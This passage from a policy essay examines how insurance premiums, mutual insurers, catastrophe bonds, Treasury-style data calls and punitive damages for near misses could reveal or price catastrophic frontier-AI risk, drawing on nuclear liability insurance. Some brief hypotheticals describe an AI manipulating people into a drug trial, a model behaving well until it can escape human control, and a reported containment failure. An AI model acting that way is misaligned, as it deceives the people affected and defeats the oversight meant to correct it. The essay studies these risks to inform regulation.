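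Three years later, Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to estimate the risk above the insured layer. They assumed that the probability of an accident falls as its damage rises, along a curve with two unknown parameters. They solved for these using the premium for the first $160 million and the NRC's probability for a worst-case accident. From the curve, they calculated that operators would have had to pay $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 for the damage that the law excused them from covering, and $22 million after Congress raised the limit on liability in 1988.

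Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found a mistake. Dubin and Rothwell had treated the insurers as paying only for accidents that did between $1 million and $160 million of damage in total. In fact the insurers pay the first $160 million of any accident, however large. Correcting this cut the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. In a later paper, Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, set out the two corrected conditions. With q now standing for the damage in millions of dollars, they are

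- the expected value of the smaller of q and 160 is $0.28 million a year;
- the chance that q exceeds 10,000 is 0.00008% a year.

The new estimates were $13.3 million per reactor per year before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

Even the smaller figure, a yearly subsidy of $2.3 million, depends on accidents far more costly than any that has happened. If the chance of an accident above $10 billion is only 0.00008% a year, those accidents must do about $2 trillion of damage on average, even after taking off 30% for an insurer's costs. That is ten times the cost of Fukushima. Neither the premium nor the NRC's probability can support such a number, so it must come from the assumed shape of the curve.

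The problem is easier to see in the Canadian half of the same paper. The operator of the Darlington plant in Ontario paid C$125,000 per reactor for C$75 million of cover. Heyes and Liston-Heyes combined that premium with ten expert scenarios, in which the worst accident had a yearly chance of one in a million or one in 100,000 and did between C$1 billion and C$100 billion of damage. The inferred subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million per reactor per year. The premium was the same in every scenario, so this 300-fold range came entirely from the experts' assumptions.

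Heyes later disowned both sets of US estimates in an article for the magazine Regulation (2002). The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true risk and has priced it correctly, but Heyes wrote that no one does. He called this "symmetric ignorance" and guessed that the subsidy could be anything from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### How the insurers set the price

The insurers' own account supports Heyes. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of 23 companies in 2019, writes all US nuclear liability insurance. Its underwriters have hardly any large losses to learn from, so they rely mainly on judgement. They consider the reactor's type, size, containment, location and operating record. Size and location usually matter most, and both have more to do with how much damage an accident would do than with how carefully the operator runs the plant.

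In the 1980s, the operator's safety record had a modest effect on the price. Dubin and Rothwell reported then that it could lower the premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%, so the worst-rated plant paid about 1.6 times as much as the best, other things being equal. In the studies of earthquakes, fires and similar hazards that the NRC reviewed in 2002, the estimated frequency of core damage varied between plants by several orders of magnitude, partly because the methods differed. A regulator could still learn from the ratings which plants worried the insurers, since the same pool judged every plant and any general overcharge would largely cancel out. But the regulator couldn't tell from them how much more dangerous those plants were.

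News of accidents has changed premiums surprisingly little. They rose only modestly after Three Mile Island and did not change after Fukushima, although one member left the insurance pool. The underwriters may have had good reason to think that American plants were safer than Fukushima, but an outsider can't tell whether that explains the unchanged premiums or whether premiums respond slowly to any evidence.

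Competition would normally push the premium towards the expected loss, but only one pool offers this cover, and an operator has to buy as much as private insurers offer on reasonable terms. An investor who thinks the price is too high has no easy way to undercut it.

Insurers also charge more when they don't trust their own estimate. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which takes nuclear insurance as a model for AI, explains this as protection against the winner's curse. Suppose the true chance of a $500 million claim is 0.1% a year, and five insurers estimate it at 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.13% and 0.2%. If each charges its expected loss, the insurer with the lowest estimate wins the business, charging $100,000 for a risk that costs $500,000 a year on average. Insurers that know this will add a margin whenever estimates are likely to differ widely. A pool without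 rivals doesn't face this bidding contest, but each member still has to decide whether the premium is worth the uncertainty.

Nobody outside the pool can measure that margin. Underwriters would charge $1.1 million if they believed the chance was 0.2% and added $100,000, or if they believed it was 0.02% and added $1 million.

The amount insurers are willing to cover may be a better guide to how they see reactor risk than the price they charge. In 1957 they offered at most $60 million per policy, or $546 million in 2019 money. By 2019 they offered $450 million, somewhat less in real terms, even though there had been only one serious accident in six decades. This suggests they remained cautious about the worst cases, although the limit also depends on how much capital insurers have and what else they could do with it.

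### Inspections and peer pressure

Because statistics are scarce, nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect the plants. According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers does this regularly and shares its reports and recommendations with the operators. An ordinary insurer might hesitate to pay for inspections, since a customer could take the advice and then move to a cheaper rival. A pool that has no rivals and sells compulsory insurance doesn't have that problem.

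A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, may have more influence. It is a mutual company owned by the utilities, and the only provider of the insurance that the NRC requires for stabilising and cleaning up the plant itself, which must be at least $1.06 billion at each site. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout reports that commentators have found the institute very effective. In one case, after a utility's managers had ignored warnings, the institute took the warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

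This is good evidence that the inspectors had power, but weaker evidence that they prevented accidents. Every US plant has the insurance, so researchers have no uninsured plants to compare. The NRC was also inspecting the same reactors and tightening its own rules after Three Mile Island. Operators had their own strong reason to be careful, since cleaning up that site cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what the insurers paid on behalf of the public.

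Regulators may still have learned more from the inspections than from the premiums. An engineer can report a badly maintained pump or a poorly trained crew, which the NRC can check, whereas the NRC would have to guess the reason for a 10% surcharge.

### The risk above the private layer

In the licence-renewal papers for Fermi 2, a reactor in Michigan, engineers estimated that its costliest plausible accident would cause $56.8 billion of damage outside the plant and had a 0.00072% chance of happening each year. The expected cost is therefore about $409,000 a year. Under the 2025 limits, that cost would be split as follows.

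| Who would pay | Part of the damage | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | First $0.5 billion | $3,600 |
| All reactor owners | Next $15.8 billion | $113,000 |
| Congress or the victims | Remaining $40.5 billion | $292,000 |

This accident would account for only $3,600 of a roughly $1.1 million premium. If engineers discovered that it would do ten times as much damage, its expected cost would rise to about $4.1 million a year. The insurers' share would still be $3,600, so they would have no reason to change the premium.

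The second layer has no market price. Owners pay nothing towards the damages until an accident happens, and then a careful owner pays the same as the one whose reactor failed. In 1987, Dubin and Rothwell estimated the effect on safety by modelling how soon utilities would install equipment that the NRC had required after Three Mile Island without a deadline. Utilities would wait 3.58 years on average if every owner faced the same $65 million payment, but only 1.65 years if installing the equipment at a plant cut the payment for that plant by 30%. The exact times depend on assumed costs and accident rates, but the difference shows how much an equal charge can weaken the incentive to improve safety.

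The federal government used to cover up to $500 million of damage above the private insurance layer, until shared payments by reactor owners replaced that cover for large reactors. Congress set the fee by law at $30 a year per 1,000 kilowatts of thermal capacity, so it reflected a reactor's size and not its safety. A reactor of 3 million kilowatts would have paid $90,000 a year. That is 0.018% of the maximum cover, but it isn't an estimate of the yearly probability of a $500 million loss, because the fee wasn't based on risk.

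For accidents this large, the NRC uses engineering models to get a second opinion on risk. It has built its own models covering every operating US reactor, using standard assumptions about equipment and human error, and has compared them with the operators' models. It also estimates how much each year's mishaps raised a plant's risk of core damage. No one has staked money on these estimates, and they could miss the same risks that the operators miss, but they can include damage that no insurer would have to pay for.

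## Compulsory insurance for frontier AI and what its prices could show

US nuclear operators have had to insure against harm to the public since 1957. Trout (2024) proposes a similar duty for frontier AI developers, who would have to insure against "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these events by the amount of damage, the technical failure that caused it, the kind of weapon involved, or the target, such as a power grid.

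Liability for these events would be strict, so a developer would pay for the damage even if it had taken proper care. It would be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer, not, say, from a company that had built a product on the model. It would also be capped. Bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect, so Trout would set the cap well above what the developer could pay alone and have insurance cover the difference. Trout argues that raising the cap far beyond $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

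Insurers could cover only a small part of that. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of cover across all its property and liability policies. The later paper suggests requiring each frontier developer to carry about $2 billion or more of cover.

Strict liability would also make premiums easier to interpret. If a developer owed damages only when a court found it negligent, its premium would depend on its chance of winning in court as well as the chance of a disaster. The insurer could then save money by helping to hide damning findings, as already happens in cyber insurance. Trout regards this as the most severe way the approach could fail.

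### When insurance makes firms more careful

Insurance can make a developer careless because somebody else pays for part of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout's 2025 framework sets out when insurers more than offset this effect. Firms must already be taking too little care, and the insurer must have the means and the motive to change that.

Trout finds the most room for improvement in rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because customers punish a faulty product but have less reason to punish a danger to strangers. Frontier developers also race for market share, share the benefits of their safety research with rivals, and often have overconfident founders. Insurers, for their part, pay most attention to policies above about $100 million. The best records belong to specialised insurers and to mutuals, which their policyholders own. Studies of pollution cover fit this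 picture. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms more careless, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them safer. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up with an interest in the answer.)

The earlier example of spending on prevention shows roughly how large these effects are. In that example, a developer with $50 billion to lose left a yearly catastrophe risk of 0.29%. If it buys $2 billion of cover at a premium that ignores safety, it has only $48 billion to lose, and the risk rises to 0.30%. If the insurer can instead observe the risk and always charges five times its expected loss, the developer behaves as if it had $58 billion to lose, and the risk falls to 0.25%.

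Both changes are small because the policy is small compared with the company. A developer with only $5 billion to lose would spend nothing on prevention, leaving the risk at 2%. If it had to buy $20 billion of cover at a premium equal to the insurer's expected loss, the risk would fall to 0.72%.

Trout thinks a broad requirement for about $100 million of cover, with catastrophes excluded, would achieve little. A better law would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, forbid exclusions for weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, and rule out pure captives, which are insurers that cover only their own parent company. A premium paid to a captive stays within the same corporate group, so a regulator can learn nothing from it. According to *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026), captives are already transforming the market for physical risks at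 data centres, so developers would probably use them for catastrophes too if the law allowed it.

### What a premium could tell a regulator

Suppose a developer reports a 0.1% yearly chance of an event that would use up a $2 billion policy, and its insurer charges $160 million a year. At the reported probability, the insurer would expect to pay out only $2 million a year, so a regulator would want to know why the premium is so high. As with nuclear plants, however, the premium gives only an upper limit on the insurer's estimate of the probability, in this case 8% ($160 million divided by $2 billion). A regulator who suspects that 0.1% is too low needs a lower limit.

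In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments and holding them liable for false ones. If the insurer's assessment put the expected loss at $30 million a year, the implied probability would be 1.5%, or fifteen times what the developer reported. The assessment seems to me more useful than the premium itself, and insurers already file their rates with state regulators.

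Comparing what one insurer charges different developers could also help, as with the ratings of nuclear plants, and so could tracking a developer's premium over time. Under Weil's proposal, the insurer would reassess the developer when it started a new frontier training run, published a model's weights or built a model with abilities beyond those already evaluated. A sharp rise in the premium after a release would be a reason to question the developer's risk figure if it had not changed, unless insurers were raising premiums generally because they had lost money elsewhere.

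A low premium might not mean the risk is low, because insurers entering a new market may undercharge to win customers and collect data on losses. Trout expects this under a broad insurance requirement. He prefers a single specialised insurer because it would have less reason to undercharge and more reason to invest in safety, but the regulator would then have only one outside opinion of the risk.

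### Whose information the insurer uses

An insurer that multiplies the developer's own 0.1% risk estimate by a standard risk load adds no independent estimate of the risk. It also gives the developer another reason to understate the risk. On a $2 billion policy priced at five times the expected loss, the developer would save $100 million a year for each percentage point it cut from its estimate.

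The insurer needs its own evidence to be independent. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and Weil suggests that AI insurers could hire specialists or pay an outside firm to evaluate models. That firm would work for a client that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed auditors. Developers would typically choose and pay those auditors, so they could shop for lenient ones, as banks did with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

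Even a well-motivated insurer may know too little. Trout accepts that almost all the relevant expertise is inside the AI industry. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a post about founding such an insurer, describes frontier laboratories as poor customers partly because they know much more than the insurer would. A regulator could ask the insurer to file its own risk estimate before seeing the developer's, and could check which tests the insurer had run itself. Neither step would reveal anything the developer had hidden from both the insurer and the regulator.

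### The market in late 2026

Insurers cover some AI failures. Weil reports that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, that underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies that cover chatbot errors, and that some cyber policies now include security failures caused by AI. Trout wrote in late 2025 that existing policies almost certainly excluded losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers were also adding exclusions for AI itself. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that this retreat could slow the technology's spread. The largest AI companies are struggling to buy as much cover as they want, according to EconoFact.

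When Trout asked insurers what they would charge for catastrophic cover, they suggested 6% to 10% of the limit, for limits up to a few hundred million dollars. Trout expects nobody to offer cover much above $500 million without government pressure.

| Type of cover | Yearly premium as a share of the limit | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | 0.05% to 0.5% | Typical policies |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3% to 3% | Typical policies |
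| Nuclear plant liability | About 0.22% | Average one-reactor site in 2025 |
| Frontier AI catastrophe | 6% to 10% | Trout's conversations with insurers |

None of these prices is yet useful for judging catastrophic AI risk. Ordinary cyber and technology policies exclude most of the worst events. The 6% to 10% range comes from conversations about policies that nobody had sold, and an insurer may name a high price because it doesn't want the business. Taken literally, the range is consistent with a yearly probability of 5% or of 0.01%, depending on the risk load.

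More cover may become available. The GovAI report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says policy limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on work such as collecting incident data, modelling catastrophes and setting standards. It says catastrophic risks will probably need separate arrangements, which might include a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds and government support.

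Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the 26 October prospectus for its share offering, warns that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance had not fully paid for a much more ordinary loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the prospectus also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company has good legal reasons to give investors broad warnings, so these passages are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks such a loss is.

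### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost, and that they need only a price at which they are willing to sell cover. They charge more when they have little evidence, which rewards developers for being open but makes the premium harder to interpret, because a high premium could reflect either high risk or a lack of evidence.

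Trout reviewed how insurers handled other catastrophes and found that they did fairly well with dangers they had thought about and very badly with those they hadn't. Cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, despite two major attacks that year. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through Covid fairly well, while business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the September 11 attacks, ordinary US commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold.

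Trout also cites a 1981 study that used nuclear premiums to infer a rate of one serious accident every 400 reactor-years. A government-commissioned report had estimated one every 20,000, and later accident data were closer to the insurers' figure. This is encouraging, but a large risk load in the premiums would have raised the insurers' apparent estimate whether or not they had judged the danger well.

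Most of this evidence concerns whole markets. A regulator checking one developer's report needs insurers that can tell a careful company from a reckless one. Trout concedes that AI insurers would struggle to do this and might rely on crude measures such as company size. AI insurers could still refuse cover to a developer that lacked basic protections, as cyber insurers do with customers that don't use multi-factor authentication.

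### A mutual owned by the developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies. With the companies' own money at stake, the insurer would enforce safety standards, have them review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Their earlier article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, takes as its model the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick.

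Developers could lend the mutual their engineers, so it would have better access to expertise than an ordinary insurer, and it would return any surplus to its members. Trout's 2025 paper suggests that the government encourage a mutual while threatening to force insurers into a pool that would charge developers more. A proposal on Lawfare would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that the responsible company couldn't pay, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that this might also lead companies to set up mutuals themselves.

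A mutual's premiums would be better evidence of which developer is most dangerous than of how dangerous they all are. Suppose five developers each have an expected loss of $20 million a year and share any shortfall equally. If one persuades the mutual to charge it only $10 million, the other four pay $8 million of the difference on average, so they have a reason to object. But if the mutual charges all five $10 million, each still expects to pay $20 million a year in total, and every member can point to a low premium until claims arrive.

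Members that wanted to reassure a regulator would therefore have a shared reason to keep premiums low. Requiring the mutual to hold a strong credit rating would help, because the rating agency would object to premiums too low to pay claims. The mutual could also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, from companies with no stake in AI. The reinsurers' prices would be a more independent check than the members' premiums.

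### Catastrophe bonds tied to safety ratings

Investors could supply the money instead. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers, adapts the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the damage.

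Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge linked to an independent safety rating, so a developer with worse practices would pay more. The bond also needs a clear trigger for payment. Court awards are accurate but slow. Measurable events, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a set amount of resources, allow faster payment but may not match the actual harm. Basing payment on total losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, but would weaken each company's incentive to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, for example by moving the money into escrow after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

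They calculate the coupon as

coupon = expected loss × (1 + risk multiple),

where the expected loss is a percentage of the investors' money. They assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide about $350 million to $500 million in total. The 2% is an assumption, so these coupons are no more informative about the danger than the figures Trout heard from insurers.

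Once investors had bought such bonds, a regulator would learn more from the coupons. The table shows the expected loss that each coupon implies under the formula.

| Coupon | Risk multiple of 2 | Risk multiple of 4 | Risk multiple of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 12% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 14% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 2.0% |

Past catastrophe bonds had multiples of roughly 2 to 5, so these estimates would be much less uncertain than those from nuclear premiums. But AI bonds might need a higher multiple, because a disaster that triggered one would probably also cause AI shares to fall, and investors dislike losing money on several investments at once.

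The surcharge also makes the coupon harder to interpret. If a safety rating sets the coupon, a high coupon reflects the rating agency's view of the risk, not investors'. A regulator could infer investors' view from the price at which they traded the bond. Suppose a one-year bond pays $114 for each $100 invested, but trades at $96. Buyers are asking for a return of nearly 19% instead of 14%. At a multiple of 5, that corresponds to about 0.8 percentage points more expected loss than the coupon allowed for.

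Reti and Weil say that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also stay away because they didn't understand the trigger or already had too much money in technology shares. And if all their information came from the developer, they would be no more independent than an insurer. Reti and Weil would therefore require public disclosure and outside audits.

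### Asking insurers about imagined disasters

A regulator can also ask insurers for estimates without making them sell anything. The US Treasury does this for terrorism. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose copying its yearly "data call" for AI. The terrorism version works as follows:

1. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes a detailed scenario.
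2. It publishes the scenario on its website and in the government's official journal.
3. Each insurer estimates its losses and divides them into six categories, such as the amount within its deductible and the government's share.
4. An outside contractor collects the answers, combines them, removes the insurers' names and sends the results to the Treasury.
5. The programme checks the totals against similar estimates from the states.

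The data call began in 2016 and has been compulsory since 2017, except for insurers with less than $10 million in relevant premiums. At least 90% of the insurers it covers respond. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The 2024 scenario specified the wind speed and the street corner in Atlanta where a radioactive car bomb explodes. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

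The data call collects estimates of how much a disaster would cost, but not of how likely it is. If insurers agreed that an AI attack would do $240 billion of damage, the expected cost would be $24 million a year at an annual probability of 0.01%, and $2.4 billion at 1%. An agency could use the damage estimate to set a fee on developers, but not to check the probability a developer reports.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) describes a fuller version in which underwriters also estimate the probability. The scenario writers would be independent of the underwriters, which is sensible because someone who has spent months on a vivid story may come to think it likely. The paper's model divides catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those imagined but not yet seen, and those that have already happened. Each round of scenarios moves some from the first group to the second.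 An analyst who relied only on past events would leave out the first two groups and understate the risk.

Underwriters are more independent than developers because they have no product launch to protect. But they would lose nothing if their probabilities were wrong, and insurers hoping for government support might gain by sounding alarmed. A regulator could give them a small financial stake with a version of Harberger's forced sale, requiring each insurer to sell a small policy at a price based on its own estimate. An insurer would then hesitate to state a probability it believed was far too low.

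### Losses that arrive together

One flaw in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of companies on the same day, and an attack method that works on one developer's model might also work on other developers' models. GovAI's report cites this concentration of risk as one reason AI is becoming harder to insure.

Correlated losses also make premiums less informative about how dangerous each developer is. Suppose an insurer sells $2 billion of cover to each of five developers, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a full claim. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year whether the claims are independent or always happen together. But European rules require it to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, which means $2 billion if the claims are independent and $10 billion if they always happen together. If capital costs 10% a year, this adds $200 million to premiums in the first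 case and $1 billion in the second, even though the developers are equally dangerous in both.

Catastrophe bonds would help supply the capital, since bond investors have far more money than insurers do. An insurer could also publish its expected loss and its capital cost separately, so that a regulator could see which one had raised the premium.

### Disasters larger than the policy

Compulsory insurance leaves most of the damage from the worst outcomes uncovered. As in nuclear insurance, the seller of a $2 billion policy has no reason to charge more for a possible $1 trillion disaster than for an equally likely $2 billion one. Weil accepts that insurers have no more at stake in such extreme risks than a paid auditor. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than the combined surplus of all US property and liability insurers, which is about $1.1 trillion.

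Weil and Trout both reply that preventing smaller disasters should help prevent larger ones. Better security against theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents would reduce ordinary claims and make a catastrophe less likely. Weil points to a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Safeguards had been weakened and a model's containment had failed, and the gravest scenarios would involve the same failures.

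This is a good argument for insurance as a safety measure, but a weaker argument that it would make developers report risk honestly. A developer whose models often escaped containment might pay a high premium, and the regulator would learn something from that. But a model that behaved well until it could do irreversible harm would produce no claims before then, so its developer could pay a low premium and report a low risk.

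## Punitive damages for near misses

Weil, who also supports compulsory insurance, would have courts make developers pay for the risk of disasters too large to insure. If an AI system caused limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer would owe damages for the risk of that catastrophe as well as for the actual harm.

Courts usually award compensatory damages, which repay victims for their losses. They sometimes add punitive damages to punish or deter. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using punitive damages to cover disasters that would leave nobody able to sue, or leave the developer and its insurers unable to pay.

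In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects and sue. A system with larger ambitions might have behaved well until it could escape human control. Before release, the developer couldn't have been sure which kind of system it had.

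### How large the award would be

For the developer to expect to pay for all the risk it creates, the award must be

expected uninsurable loss ÷ chance of a near miss that reaches court.

Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $50 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $5 billion a year. If the chance of a near miss that a court can try is 5% a year, the award has to be $100 billion for expected damages to equal that loss.

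The award also equals the cost of the catastrophe divided by the expected number of near misses per catastrophe, which is 500 in this example. The table shows how much the award depends on that number.

| Yearly chance of a triable near miss | Near misses per catastrophe | Award | Expected yearly payment if the developer can pay at most $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | $5 trillion | $50 million |
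| 1% | 100 | $500 billion | $500 million |
| 5% | 500 | $100 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 10% | 1,000 | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| 50% | 5,000 | $10 billion | $5 billion |

A developer with $50 billion to lose bears the full $5 billion a year only if there are at least 1,000 near misses per catastrophe. Weil similarly argues that 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe would let punitive damages cover harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum, but that 10 would probably be too few to deter the most extreme risks. So the award can run into the same judgment-proof problem it is meant to solve. Compulsory insurance would help, but the largest existing policies are around $10 billion, according to the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

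The full formula, in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, divides the bill among different kinds of harm:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

Here S is the punitive award in one case, and N is the expected uninsurable loss. CP is the harm to the plaintiffs, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. EP is an elasticity. It is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiffs' kind of harm also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

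Suppose a system has a 5% chance each year of deceiving people and a 5% chance of leaking private data, and either would cause $100 million of harm. CT is then $10 million a year. If the elasticities are 1 for deception and 0.2 for leaks, the award is about $83 billion for deception and $17 billion for a leak. The developer still expects to pay $5 billion a year in total, but it has five times as much to gain from preventing deception as from preventing leaks.

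Weil suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm a system has actually done, but that would make the award far too small. In the first example, after a single near miss, CP and CT would be equal and the award would be $5 billion, so the developer would expect to pay only $250 million a year.

Robin Hanson earlier proposed a simpler version in which damages would increase with the number of warning signs present from a fixed list. Weil replies in the interview that the items aren't all yes-or-no questions and don't deserve equal weight. A legislature could still write a fixed formula into law if researchers found one whose inputs juries could estimate.

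### Trout's four objections

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, which proposes the government fee based on an expert survey, raises four objections to Weil's plan. The first is that the plan is legally new and may violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and Weil says there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. In *State Farm Insurance v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million in a case with $1 million of compensatory damages. It indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. If a near miss did $100 million of harm, punitive damages of nine times that would be $900 million, less than 1% of the award in the first example. The court later held that a state can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant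 for injuring people outside the case (Colby 2008).

Weil accepts that judges are unlikely to make the change on their own and puts more hope in legislation. A statute would give developers notice, which might satisfy part of the court's concern about due process, but it wouldn't obviously solve the problem of the ratio. Weil also concedes that legislatures almost never make suing easier. They might also have to change wrongful-death laws, because most states' laws give no value to the victim's own lost life and, read literally, would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero.

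Trout's second objection is that harms correlated with a catastrophe may be hard to find. Weil answers that punitive damages can influence a developer that has had no near misses, as long as it expects that one would probably come before any catastrophe. But Weil agrees that if near misses are unlikely, governments will need other tools, such as an approval process like the one for new drugs.

The third objection is that courts' estimates would be erratic. Weil thinks errors matter little if they average out, but this is true only if the developer can pay even the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, but juries are equally likely to choose $20 billion or $180 billion. A developer that can pay at most $100 billion then expects to pay $60 billion.

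The evidence on juries isn't encouraging. *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) found that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards. According to a book reviewed in Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, jurors share moral intuitions about how bad the conduct was, but the amounts they award are erratic and unpredictable. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* disputes some of this research, criticising the argument that juries are poor risk managers because an accident seems more likely after it has happened. Weil's formula is vulnerable to this hindsight bias because N must be the loss a reasonable person would have expected before the release.

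Trout's last objection is that the signal to developers would be weak and indirect, so they might prefer good lawyers to safer models. A developer facing a $100 billion award would gain by spending $1 billion on lawyers if doing so cut its chance of losing by more than one percentage point. In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, Viscusi compared accident rates, chemical spills and other measures in states with and without punitive damages and found no evidence of a significant deterrent effect. That comparison may miss some deterrence, because a company that sells nationwide faces punitive damages in many states wherever it is based.

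Weil's partial answer is that the prospect of paying damages would strengthen cautious people inside the company. If a test found dangerous behaviour, a developer could cheaply train away that one symptom or wait for better tools. Staff who wanted to wait could argue that waiting would save money. The law also wouldn't have to specify the right precautions, which developers are better placed to find.

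### A risk estimate as evidence

The formula depends on what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated, so a jury would want to see the developer's own figure. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) expects courts to consider developers' actual risk practices, whether they learn of them through public documents, audits or subpoenas. More documents are becoming available, since California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

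This gives developers a strong reason to file a low figure. Suppose a developer believes the yearly risk of a $50 trillion catastrophe is 0.01% but files 0.001%. If the jury accepts the filed figure, the award falls from $100 billion to $10 billion, and the developer's expected cost falls by $4.5 billion a year.

A false filing could also expose the developer to punitive damages, even under existing law. If internal messages show that it believed the risk was 0.01%, the low figure it filed is evidence of recklessness. But if the jury then only restores the $100 billion award, lying still costs less on average than honesty unless the lie is always exposed. If the jury instead triples the award to $300 billion, and the developer can pay it, honesty costs less once the chance of exposure exceeds about 31%.

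Honest risk analysis can be used against a company in court. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion over burns to passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analysed fire risks and the cost of design changes. Chrysler faced a $250 million punitive award after a child died when a minivan's rear door opened. The plaintiffs pointed out that the company had studied the latch but not changed it, although a better part would have cost 50 cents per vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling.

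In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested this reaction on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Participants were more likely to award punitive damages when a company had weighed risk against cost, even if its analysis was sound. When the company had placed a higher value on safety, they used that value as a starting point and awarded more. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun found the result unsurprising after the outcry over the Ford Pinto, which Ford had decided not to make safer for $11 a car.

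An AI developer that carefully estimated a 1% risk and released its model anyway could look worse to a jury than one that never made an estimate. Developers therefore have a good legal reason to publish grades such as "very low" and avoid putting numbers in writing.

### Protecting honest figures

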